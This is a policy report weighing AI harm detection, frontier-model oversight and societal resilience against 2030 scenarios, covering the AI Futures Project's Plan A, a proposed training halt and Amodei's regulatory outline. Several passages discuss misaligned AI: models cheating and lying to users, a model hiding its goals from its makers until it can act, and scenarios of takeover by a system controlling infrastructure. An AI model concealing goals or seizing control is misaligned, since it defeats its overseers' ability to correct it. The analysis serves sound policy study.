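# Choosing among AI policy programmes when the future of AI is deeply uncertain

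## The three programmes and the uncertainty they face

Governments can act on artificial intelligence in three broad ways. They can look for the harm that AI already does, check and constrain the people who build and deploy it, or study how the rest of society might absorb it. All three take money, specialist staff and legislative time, and governments have little of these to spare for AI. They also have no agreed forecast. Informed people expect anything from a slowdown to machines that outperform experts at nearly every mental task by 2030, and the best way to spend any additional money depends a good deal on who is right.

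In late 2026 the leading AI models work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, and in some fields they outperform experts. In March 2024, the longest software tasks that models could complete about half the time were those that take a person four minutes. By February 2026 they were those that take a person 12 hours, according to figures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, released later, were much more capable than earlier models of carrying out large cyberattacks without human direction, and newer models have followed. Developers still have no reliable way to make a model act as its operators intend.

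### What each programme does

A programme is a sustained line of public effort with one main aim. Harm detection aims to find and measure harm from AI in use. For example, the US government has planned an information-sharing centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks, and the centre would then alert the others. Another measure is monitoring how people use AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, sorted more than 1,000 public interfaces between models and outside tools into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it saw a growing number of new interfaces in finance that let models act, for instance by moving assets, whereas earlier ones had mostly let them read and analyse data. The survey showed where harm would probably occur, though it did not find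 any harm itself.

Oversight means checking and constraining those who build or deploy AI. The standard example is testing before release, as when government scientists examine whether a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Another example is compulsory audit. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to have a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The strictest forms of oversight include powers to block or delay, which the US Commerce Department used in 2026 when it put export controls on two Anthropic models.

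The third programme, societal integration research, studies how work, schools, law, security and public institutions can integrate AI, and which measures help. For example, Britain's health department tested its current plans against three imagined AI futures and interviewed clinicians, regulators and outside experts to find out where the plans would fail. A cross-departmental unit on the future of work has been analysing how automation affects productivity and growth.

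Some measures could fit more than one programme, but most can be classified by what they act on. Testing before release counts as oversight because it acts on a developer before the public has the product, even though it also produces evidence of danger, as harm detection does. Incident reporting counts as harm detection because it produces a record of harm from products in use, even where a law compels companies to file the reports. Defences built into society count as integration, although fear of harm is the reason for building them. Examples include a hospital that can keep working when its AI systems fail, and research on how power companies can find their own software flaws before attackers do.

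Organisations do not divide their work along these lines. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has instructions to build tests, monitor the AI landscape and help set up the information-sharing centre, so its budget pays for two programmes.

### Why the programmes compete

"Effort" covers public money, specialists' working time, and a legislature's time and political attention. The choice is about how to use the next unit of each, such as where to send the next twenty specialists or which bill gets the one free slot.

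CAISI, for example, is tightly constrained, with about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that doing everything the government has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million a year. IFP also costed a $26 million version, which would run basic tests on new models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity for the information-sharing centre and none for working AI-specific incident response into industry standards. With a budget of that size, CAISI would have to prioritise. It would keep the basic tests but do less to detect harms, have less contact with industry, and give less advice on what the intelligence agencies should collect about foreign AI.

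Staff are harder to divide among the programmes than money. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute lists over 100 technical staff, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Even so, a person who can design a test for dangerous biological knowledge is often the same person who could interpret misuse logs, and cannot do both this year. Integration research draws more on economists, lawyers and people who know schools or hospitals, so it competes with the other two programmes mainly for money and ministers' attention.

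Money is the easiest of the constraints to lift. The sums are small for a government, and IFP points out that $84 million is roughly the price of a single F-35 fighter. But even a government willing to pay for everything may be held back by its legislature. In June 2026 members of the House of Representatives tried to raise CAISI's authorised funding towards the $100 million in the draft Act, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. The Act itself has stalled over a clause that would override state laws. In Britain, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. By December, ministers had decided to seek common international safeguards through the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law (*Britain prioritises international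 agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

Legislative time matters because a funded body without legal authority can only give advice. Transformer found that nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed CAISI, and that its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to block the two Anthropic models.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A government that has a century of river records faces risk when it insures against floods. It knows roughly how likely each flood is, so it can multiply each loss by its probability and compare the total with the price of a dam. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

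The usual definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the driving forces fit together, what probabilities to put on the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The study proposed robust decision making in response, a search for policies that do acceptably well across many futures.

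The capability of AI systems fits the definition well. Task length rose 180-fold in 23 months, from four minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three months. The Government Office for Science also cites a doubling time of about seven months, from earlier research. If task length grew from 12 hours at the seven-month rate until the end of 2027, models would manage tasks of about 106 hours, a bit more than two and a half working weeks. At the three-month rate, they would manage about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year. Past data alone cannot settle which rate to project forward. Progress could slow if growth in computing power slackens or if developers run out of public human-written text, which may happen before 2030. It could speed up if AI automates AI research. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted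 experts who reported low confidence in their ability to predict the pace. The paper sets out four paths, from a stall to an acceleration, and rules none of them out.

The speed of AI adoption is also uncertain. In 2026, only about a quarter of British firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Past technologies have spread at very different speeds. Electrification took decades, much longer than the smartphone.

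Experts disagree about what determines whether AI can be controlled. Current techniques for making models behave well, and for detecting when they don't, may be enough. Or the problem may be fundamental, because systems that learn from rewards can learn to pursue them in harmful ways, and a system more intelligent than its overseers could hide this.

Even the direction of AI's effect on employment is uncertain. The Government Office for Science quotes an estimate that AI could perform, assist with or speed up some of the tasks in about 70% of British jobs. That estimate does not show whether employment would fall. Cheaper services might raise demand and create work, or lost wages might reduce demand.

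International cooperation depends on what other states choose, and states respond to each other's choices. Rivalry tends to weaken safety standards, but a series of bad incidents could lead rivals to negotiate.

Time may resolve some of this uncertainty. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) applied a list of types of uncertainty to public-sector AI. She argued that more information can reduce uncertainty about facts, but does not necessarily reduce uncertainty about what is possible or how to frame the decision. She added that people can often foresee technical progress in rough outline, but that its social effects are much harder to predict. The Government Office for Science goes further and holds that more data cannot resolve uncertainty at all, which seems too strong. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, considered it plausible that AI would plateau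 at about the level it had reached by then, but the models of 2026 have already passed that level. Evidence can therefore rule out some futures, even if it does not give probabilities for the rest. A few trends also look fairly settled. The Government Office for Science expects capability and adoption to keep rising to 2030, and a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced development.

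### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published its updated scenarios in June 2026 so that departments could test policies against a shared set of futures. This report uses the same scenarios to compare the three programmes.

The method dates from 2023. The office worked with more than 70 experts to pick five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important to the future of AI and hard to predict. It gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other removed the incoherent combinations and left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and the narratives, and it separated labour displacement from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It also replaced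 one scenario with a more hopeful one to balance the set. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
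| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Security" covers whether systems stay under control and how far criminals and hostile states can exploit them. A high score on security is good, but a high score on labour displacement means more people out of work.

The scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, it causes less disruption than people expected. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at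 virtually all cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, the only scenario on this trajectory, the leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure.

The five scenarios have gaps that matter for choosing a programme. The top capability score appears only with the worst security score, so no scenario shows very powerful AI that stays under control. The office's reason, that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, is plausible. But if a policy looks good in Take-Off, users cannot tell whether that is because of the speed or the loss of control. The office concedes that high capability could also coexist with low adoption, but it did not write up that combination. No scenario shows AI progress stalling either, since even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The office deliberately left any intervention by the British government out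 of all five scenarios so that users can add a policy and ask what changes.

The office declined to say how likely each scenario is, and Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for theirs. Treating the five scenarios as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on what is counted. Take-off has a one in five chance if each scenario is equally likely, but a one in three chance if each trajectory is. Some forecasters publish probabilities, but how far to trust them is disputed.

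### Four answers

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do first. Some would start with oversight, because a few companies build the most powerful systems and some mistakes could not be undone after release. They are thinking mostly of Take-Off. Others would start with integration, because AI will spread whatever regulators do and the damage depends heavily on how ready workplaces and public services are. They can point to Transformation Economy, where the systems mostly work as intended and the harm comes through the labour market.

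The case for detection first is that a government that cannot see which harms are growing will constrain the wrong companies and prepare for the wrong shocks. The last answer is to mix the programmes and adjust the proportions as evidence arrives. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues for arrangements that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, with stricter controls that take effect when named warning signs appear. Xavier has not tested this framework, which works only if the signs appear early enough to act on.

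## The case for putting oversight of frontier AI first

People who would put oversight first worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Their greatest fear is superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Such a system might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and people might then be unable to stop it, as in the Take-Off scenario.

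### The argument and its premises

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that preventing AI that could permanently disempower humanity should come before anything else, because humanity would not recover from it. Scher and colleagues think advanced AI may also bring economic disruption, wars, engineered diseases and police states, but that humanity would probably survive all of these.

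Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI has a serious chance of causing harm that nobody can undo.
2. Preventing such harm matters more than any other aim of AI policy.
3. The means of control must exist before the dangerous capability does.
4. The other programmes are worth little if people lose control of AI.
5. Oversight can keep AI under control.

Without the last of these, the others are only reasons to worry.

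The evidence that AI could do irreversible harm is partly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Nobody can check such estimates against a track record. Scher and colleagues also give a technical reason for concern. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust those weights to give the model a chosen goal. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Together, this evidence suggests that the chance of irreversible harm is not negligible, though it does not establish a figure of 10%.

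It is harder to say how much more prevention should count than other aims. If it had absolute priority, a government could spend nothing on schools as long as more spending on prevention would reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. Maximin, the rule of judging each policy by its worst outcome, can have the same result. Weighing outcomes by their size is more reasonable. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, which would easily justify the $84 million a year that CAISI needs. But nobody knows whether the money would have that effect, a thousandth of it, or none.

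Delay can also do irreversible harm. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander points out that a world waiting for safe AI remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. He thinks the world could still wait decades, though not centuries.

The case for having control before capability rests on the risk of hidden failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable model with the wrong goals may realise that its makers would consider them wrong, and conceal them until it no longer needs to. Engineers usually improve things by watching them fail, but here the first failure they see might be one they cannot repair. Scher and colleagues add that no reliable method predicts when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous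 model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. These are good reasons to start early, but they don't show how long the work will take, and advocates of oversight disagree about that by decades.

It also seems right that the other programmes would be worth little if people lost control of AI, but this counts heavily against them only for someone who already thinks the odds of keeping control are poor. Suppose a retraining scheme is worth 100 units if people keep control and nothing if they lose it. Its expected value is 90 units if the chance of keeping control is 90%, and 25 units if the chance is 25%.

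Scher and colleagues have a separate reason for not relying on defences built into society. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could get capable AI before anyone has secured hospitals and power grids.

Whether oversight could keep AI under control depends on what it consists of, and its advocates have proposed very different things.

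### Plan A: a verified slowdown

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The six authors present the new scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. They wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think most AI policy proposals no longer seem workable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

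In the story, the two countries make the deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the steps. During the first year, both countries stop all new training but keep running the models they have. Companies that have bought AI chips equivalent to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s declare their purchases. The threshold then falls until it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres and fits devices that show whether anyone is training a model there.

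Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need time to be confident of safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research, although customers' use of AI stays private. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best systems. Finally, progress has to be reversible. Kokotajlo worries that computing power keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much. The proposed remedy is for each country to build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, so that whichever country broke the deal would lose its new chips. The Chinese data centres would be in Canada and the American ones in Mongolia.

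By 2035 AI matches the best human experts, and the governments stop it from becoming more capable. They confine the models to guarded data centres, where models from different companies monitor each other. They use the models to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend. Progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

The plan would fail if either side could hide a large project. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce runaway progress. Kokotajlo says the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also found that checking compliance in data centres looks possible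 within a few years, given serious effort. Because somebody has to design, build and install the hardware first, a government that wanted the option of such a deal in 2029 would have to start paying for this work now.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the plan's main mechanism, in which each country sees all the other's AI research, objects to whatever looks dangerous, and perhaps negotiates a ban. Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no procedure for making such decisions. If inspectors found a dangerous experiment, the two rival governments would still have to agree to stop it.

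The project also compared Plan A with its rivals. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each is to happen. Hamamoto reproduces the figures:

| Plan | What it involves | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
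|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China, open research | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage of China's AI projects to gain time for safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | A race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

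Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the alternatives in the table. The authors are also judging their own plan, but their estimates are useful for seeing what the argument implies. By these estimates, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points compared with a race. Domestic regulation, which the United States could adopt without asking China, raises it by 20. A year spent making Plan A more likely, in place of a race, would therefore be better than a year spent on domestic regulation only if shifting probability to Plan A is less than about 2.4 times as hard. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it.

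Plan A would still leave a serious risk of catastrophe, even by its authors' estimates. Lifland's figures imply a 28% chance of takeover under the plan, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%.

### A halt on the way to superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft agreement would also begin with the United States and China, but they think it must eventually cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did.

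The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

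Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. This cap fits the thresholds fairly well. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the banned level. However, they would need only two weeks to reach 10²² operations, so a small group could secretly do some of the training that the agreement is meant to monitor.

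The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes training harder to monitor, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban is meant to stop algorithmic improvements, which have been cutting the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 16 chips could do what takes 432 today, and a limit would have to be below one chip to give the protection that a 16-chip limit gives now. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

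The halt would end once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for instance after years of successful alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic, but suggests that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

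### Amodei's outline: rules without a pause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

His outline for American legislation would make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps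 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

Some of this has political support. A White House accord calls for similar evaluators across the industry, and the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

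The three proposals differ greatly in severity:

| | New frontier models | AI research | Who must agree | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Bans on work towards superintelligence | The US and China, then every country | Potentially decades |
| Plan A | No training in the first year, then a rising limit on capability | Allowed, but nearly all public | The US and China, then most countries | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
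| Amodei's outline | Allowed unless the government blocks them | Allowed, with a wait before new models can assist | The US Congress | 60–90 days per model at first |

The gap comes mostly from different views of how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

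### How much time small measures gain

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

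The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. Because research continues during the training delay, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if the company keeps it up throughout a take-off, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

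An estimated two or three days are gained from 42 days without pretraining, and about 14 from 14 days without the newest AI model's help in research, so what a rule restricts can matter more than how long it lasts. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and Kokotajlo gives the example of reserving 80% of companies' computing power for serving customers. The estimates come from a model built by people who expect AI to automate its own development soon. If people remain the bottleneck in research, losing access to the newest AI model would matter less.

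Small measures can also do good without causing much delay. Six weeks of security work may prevent the theft of a model, a benefit that estimates of lost time would not include. Amodei also thinks the delay hurts Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay can therefore set one company back considerably and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

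Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If the danger is as close as he fears, he is right that the wait is too short. On these estimates, a government has to choose between measures that a legislature might pass soon, which would gain weeks or months, and the plan that would gain years, which its own authors give at most a 15% chance of happening.

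### Objections to nonproliferation

Many measures in these proposals are forms of nonproliferation, meaning they limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", criticised this approach in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity because of expected rather than actual harm, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

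This test is sensible, and some forms of oversight pass it better than others. Amodei's outline is precautionary, but it would go through Congress and give companies a defined process. A developer is only indirectly responsible if a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but more directly responsible if a model it built escapes its control. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly discuss misuse, so their case is weaker against rules that aim to prevent a loss of control.

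Critics of oversight argue that AI has no physical bottleneck. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Defenders reply that advanced chips are a bottleneck. Only a few factories make them, a single Dutch company makes the machines those factories need, and the largest data centres are visible from space. This is a good reply about training the next frontier model, which takes thousands of chips in one place. It doesn't help much once a model's weights are public, since anyone can copy them. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

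Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation gains very little time. Rival states can match the best models within months, and the public can soon use comparable ones by downloading them or through the companies' online services. But a few months can help defenders. Suppose a hospital network needs ten weeks to find and fix the flaws that a new model could exploit, and attackers get a comparable model twelve weeks after the first is built. If the developer gives the network early access, it can fix the flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the network is exposed for ten weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They add that the extra time helps only if someone uses it to improve defences, so this kind of oversight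 depends on work that belongs to another programme.

A delay of months does less to prevent loss of control, because a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on covering every country. Kokotajlo adds that China's lag is not fixed, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow if American progress did.

The worry about escalating state power is harder to answer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that enforce nonproliferation to license models, then restrict downloadable ones, and perhaps eventually control where researchers may travel. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan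 challenge advocates of strong measures to say where governments should stop.

Scher and colleagues propose limits on these controls, but their own estimates support the worry that the controls would concentrate power. If research bans failed to stop algorithms from improving, their threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²² within roughly four years to give the same protection, and the controls would reach smaller and smaller users of computing power. Their best reply is that the alternative may concentrate power even more. They estimate that if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They would also limit abuse by defining each power narrowly and having several countries share control. These safeguards would reduce the danger, but a government with a register of AI researchers and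 the power to forbid their work would still be new in most democracies.

Kapoor and Narayanan's last objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not survive a new kind of AI that needed far less computing power. This is a strong reason not to rely on oversight alone, but the time gained through oversight may still be valuable.

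### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. It is natural to suspect this when the head of a leading AI company asks for laws that would bind his competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress gives the suspicion some support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators,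 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws. If hidden failures are the main danger, evidence that a risk is imminent could arrive too late for the government to act on it.

Other evidence points the other way. Amodei's November outline would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied with the new rules could still be sued. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators have also been negotiating their own bill to let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, so Anthropic is not alone in proposing such clauses. The strictest proposals come from nonprofits that have no models to sell.

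Capture would do the most damage in the details of what counts as an unacceptable risk, who pays the evaluators, and how long a new model has to wait. A government needs its own specialists to settle these details without relying on the companies.

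## The case for putting resilience and societal integration first

Most oversight proposals target the companies that build AI. People who would put integration first think most of the harm, and most of the chances to prevent it, come later, when people use the AI. The fullest statement of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, and they offer this as a median forecast that could be wrong.

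### Why slow adoption affects where to defend

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms start using the products, and workplaces, laws and habits adapt. A sudden advance in methods doesn't speed up the later stages much, because each has its own speed limit.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety limits the use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems are harder to check. The company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases on the wards. One input in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics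 for sepsis, which nobody could know when a prediction would be useful.

Elsewhere, organisations limit the pace of change. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Testing in the physical world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as earlier ones proved safe.

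If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, governments have time to see how people use AI and respond before its largest effects arrive.

They also argue that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The main defences therefore have to be downstream of the model, at the points an attack would target. For phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and for biological weapons, it means screening orders for dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on much the same defences against misaligned AI, and they add that a system would have to perform reliably on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones.

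The argument about harmless-looking requests would hold even if AI spread in months, though there would be less time to build the defences. It is weaker when the purpose is obvious from the request, as with a request for detailed instructions for making a virus more dangerous. Few legitimate users would miss such instructions, so it makes sense to block them in the model as well. Testing a system on small tasks first also gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can manage, but the people most worried about loss of control dispute this.

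### Four groups of measures

Resilience, in their account, means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures that people have proposed into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for good policy and technical defences, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
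3. Protecting people directly, through early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, compulsory incident reports, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
4. Spreading AI and the control of it, through competition between developers (including freely downloadable models), wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

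Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They don't claim this for the fourth, which includes open models, competition and multiple regulators. These would help if AI is normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously for now, while becoming better prepared to change course.

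Some of these measures would be easier to reverse than others. A government that regrets having two regulators can merge them, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are public. A model whose release looked sensible in 2027 would still be available to everyone in 2030, whatever researchers had learned by then.

The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, doubts that spreading AI would make society more resilient. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money after an attack would find it easier in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor are instead concerned that one flaw in a model everybody uses would expose everybody at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Both points seem right. Variety limits the damage from a single flaw, but it also makes it harder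 for a government to stop a particular user or model.

"No regret" is also a stronger claim than "helpful". A campaign to teach the public about AI might do some good in every future and still be a poor use of money that could have paid for hospital backups. Narayanan and Kapoor do not give the costs and benefits that would settle this. Some of their measures, such as compulsory incident reports and transparency rules for developers, also fall outside the integration programme. A government that followed their advice would spend on all three programmes, though most of what was new would be the defences it built outside the AI industry.

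### How adaptation works: the example of a cyberattack

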